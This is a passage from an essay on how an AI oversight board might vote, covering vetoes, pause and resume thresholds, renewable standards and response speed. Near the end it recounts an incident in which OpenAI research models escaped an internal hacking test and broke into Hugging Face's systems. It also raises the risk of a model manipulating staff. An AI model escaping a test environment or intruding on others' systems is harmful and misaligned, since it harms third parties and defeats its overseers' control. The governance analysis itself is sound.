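If a single member could veto a decision, some members would hold out for concessions. If a 30-day hold would cost a developer $90 million, the last objector could demand almost that much to drop her objection, perhaps as free access to the developer's models or a contract for her organisation.

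Aarne and Petrie expect the same problem among governments if rules expire without a way to renew them. An approver could demand excessive concessions for its signature. They describe a worse case, in which a government secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. That government could then use a veto meant to restrain AI development to disable its competitors while continuing its own work.

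Hassabis's plan includes industry seats, which creates a more ordinary danger: a rival company could profit from delaying the model under review. If one of the nine members always objects, a single-veto rule blocks every release. If blocking takes three objections, at least two of the other eight members must also object, which happens for 19 per cent of safe models, up from the original 5 per cent. Two such rivals raise the figure to 52 per cent, and three can block everything. The board could require competitors to sit out votes on each other's models, or at least give them fewer seats than it takes to block.

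A developer might also ignore the board or leave it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that an outside board can bind a company by contract but can't physically make it comply. The worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. They also suggest a clause allowing the company's directors to override the board by the same voting majority the board reached. Under such a clause, unanimity would have one advantage, because only unanimous directors could overrule a unanimous board.

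Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a contract to be weakest when it matters most, because a laboratory ordered to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They propose that binding stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't have to slow down alone. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could also insist on supervision before doing business with a developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the arrangement would bind only willing companies, and that lasting oversight needs legislation.

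Giving the developer a veto would remove one reason for it to leave, and Maggi and Morelli's work suggests that a veto can make sense when nobody can enforce a decision. But the veto would keep the developer in the body by letting it block any decision that might have made it leave. Outsiders could easily mistake its continued membership for effective oversight.

### Different thresholds for pausing and resuming

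Unanimity does worst when the decision is whether to order a stop. All nine members object to only 4 per cent of dangerous models, and to none if the developer has a seat. Even a supermajority of seven would stop only 46 per cent.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal avoids this problem by making a pause easy to start and hard to end. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at every cognitive task. Technical staff would be the first to see signs of danger, so any one of them could halt a training run. A designated contact would carry out the instruction, and would be kept away from the model in case it tried to manipulate them.

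The person who asked for the halt would then justify it in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would ultimately decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone might abuse this power to sabotage the project, which is why a junior employee couldn't extend the pause alone.

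The board could use simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions, such as adopting new testing methods or changing reporting requirements. It would need a supermajority for more consequential and potentially irreversible decisions, including resuming training after a pause or using a new model inside the project. Before each major stage of development, technical teams would also have to present a structured argument that the system was safe, and the board would have to approve the stage by a supermajority.

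This division makes sense only because all her examples of irreversible decisions are decisions to go ahead, so a failed vote leaves the model off. If the board instead voted on whether to stop a running model, the same thresholds would tend to leave it running. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a threshold can bias a board towards inaction.

*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by setting a threshold for each action. More than 33 per cent of a project's governing body could order a pause, or one person could in safety-critical circumstances. Stopping the project would take more than half, and winding it down more than 66 per cent. On a nine-member board, that means three, five and six votes. The projects it covers may be much smaller than a frontier developer, but the principle that more lasting interruptions should require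 more support still applies.

The nine-seat board could combine these ideas. One member could order a pause of a few hours, and three objections could keep the model paused while the board investigated. If members voted as they did before, the board would briefly pause 61 per cent of the safe models it reviewed. The longer pause would affect only 5 per cent of safe models and 99.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Even a few hours' pause could disrupt hospitals or banks that depend on a model, so the board might restrict the one-person pause to training runs and internal tests.

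### Setting a standard and keeping it current

Members setting a safety standard may agree about the danger and still want different amounts of protection, so the probabilities in the nine-seat example matter less here. Under unanimity, the member who wants the least protection limits how strict the standard can be, as on the five-member board. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect the most risk-tolerant approver to largely determine the chip rules. A larger group is likely to include someone even more tolerant of risk, and will take longer to agree.

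They discuss an alternative, **k-of-n approval**, in which a change needs *k* of the *n* available votes, such as seven of nine. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a multinational company might have enough influence to negotiate for a vote. Under seven of nine, a state with three votes could block a change alone, while a state with one or two would need others to vote against it too.

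Aarne and Petrie doubt that major powers would accept being outvoted. Other states could collude on a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, or threaten such a rule to force that country to share its technology. Any major power would probably demand enough votes to protect itself, which would restore its veto. However, the ability to overrule one state might prevent it from gaining too much power. Governments might accept k-of-n approval if they didn't know which of them would be outvoted, much as Buchanan and Tullock's members choose a rule before knowing which side they will be on.

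A **baseline ruleset** would make losing a vote less threatening, because an outvoted state's computers would not shut down. If the current rules expired, the chips would revert to restrictive rules that still allowed small computations and perhaps most uses of existing models. Aarne and Petrie admit that this would be technically very difficult at first. They also expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

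A board writing safety standards could use the same structure without special chips:

- A new standard needs seven of nine votes.
- Each standard expires after three months.
- Five members can renew the existing standard unchanged.
- If nobody musters five votes, a baseline applies, under which companies can keep offering approved models but can't release new ones.

No single member could freeze the industry under these rules, and a developer that wanted to release new models would have a reason to bargain before the standard expired. The weak point is renewal, because five members who are comfortable with outdated tests could keep extending them. Raising the renewal threshold would prevent that but bring back the hold-outs. Hold-outs are a worse problem in a very small group. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers, any two could refuse to extend the rules and make demands of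 the third.

They also consider a ratchet, which lets rules become looser over time but never stricter. After a serious accident, governments might ban all large computations and then permit particular kinds as evidence accumulated. If every approver had to agree to each relaxation, the most cautious one would determine how quickly the rules loosened, instead of the most risk-tolerant. But nobody could add a restriction when new evidence revealed another danger.

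### How quickly members would have to act

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. Fortune (2026) reports that the models reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory, a tool that stores software packages.

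The table compares this incident, and some proposed timetables, with how long unanimous committees have taken.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Hugging Face ends the attack after detecting it | 2 days |
| Talks on Public Service Loan Forgiveness (no consensus) | 3 days |
| OpenAI confirms to Hugging Face that its models were responsible | About 10 days after the intrusion |
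| Testing before release in Hassabis's plan | Up to 30 days |
| Talks on student loans (consensus) | Under 10 weeks |
| OpenAI recognises the significance of unauthorised traffic first seen in May | About 2 months |
| Talks on areas short of medical care (no consensus) | 14 months |
| Average American negotiated rule, from announcement to final text | 835 days |

The 13-hour figure comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, gives the times for ending the attack and confirming who was responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the two-month figure.

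No voting rule could have prevented the worst of this delay, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to vote on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

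A veto on releases wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI hadn't released the research model. The board would have needed power over internal tests and access to the May traffic records. A single member with that power and access might have paused the tests weeks before the attack, although OpenAI's engineers saw some of the same traffic and didn't understand its wider significance.

A board still has to meet after someone recognises an emergency. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board normally gives members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, with an exception for imminent emergencies. Google's short-lived AI ethics council planned to meet four times a year. Two days' notice is short for a board, but the agents took over the clusters in barely half a day. To stop such an attack, a board would have to let a duty officer act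 before it votes.

A decision about a release allows more time, but models change quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 25 per cent on a very hard mathematics benchmark only months after its predecessor, o1, scored 2 per cent. Members who needed a year to agree on how to test o1 would have ended up with a test for a much weaker model than o3. A process that took 835 days would span about nine of the quarterly updates that Hassabis proposes.

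The student-loan committee shows that unanimity doesn't always take that long. It had a fixed schedule, an official draft to start from and a credible default. An AI board with the same advantages could probably update a standard within a few months, but it would still be much too slow to order an emergency stop.

A slow board could agree in advance on a trigger for emergencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a stock exchange that halts trading when prices cross a fixed threshold, so nobody has to decide in a panic. The board might agree that any unauthorised internet access during a test ends the test immediately, and staff could apply that rule within minutes. But somebody still has to define the trigger and judge whether an event has met it. If members must agree unanimously on the definition, the developer's representative can insist on one that excludes most real incidents.
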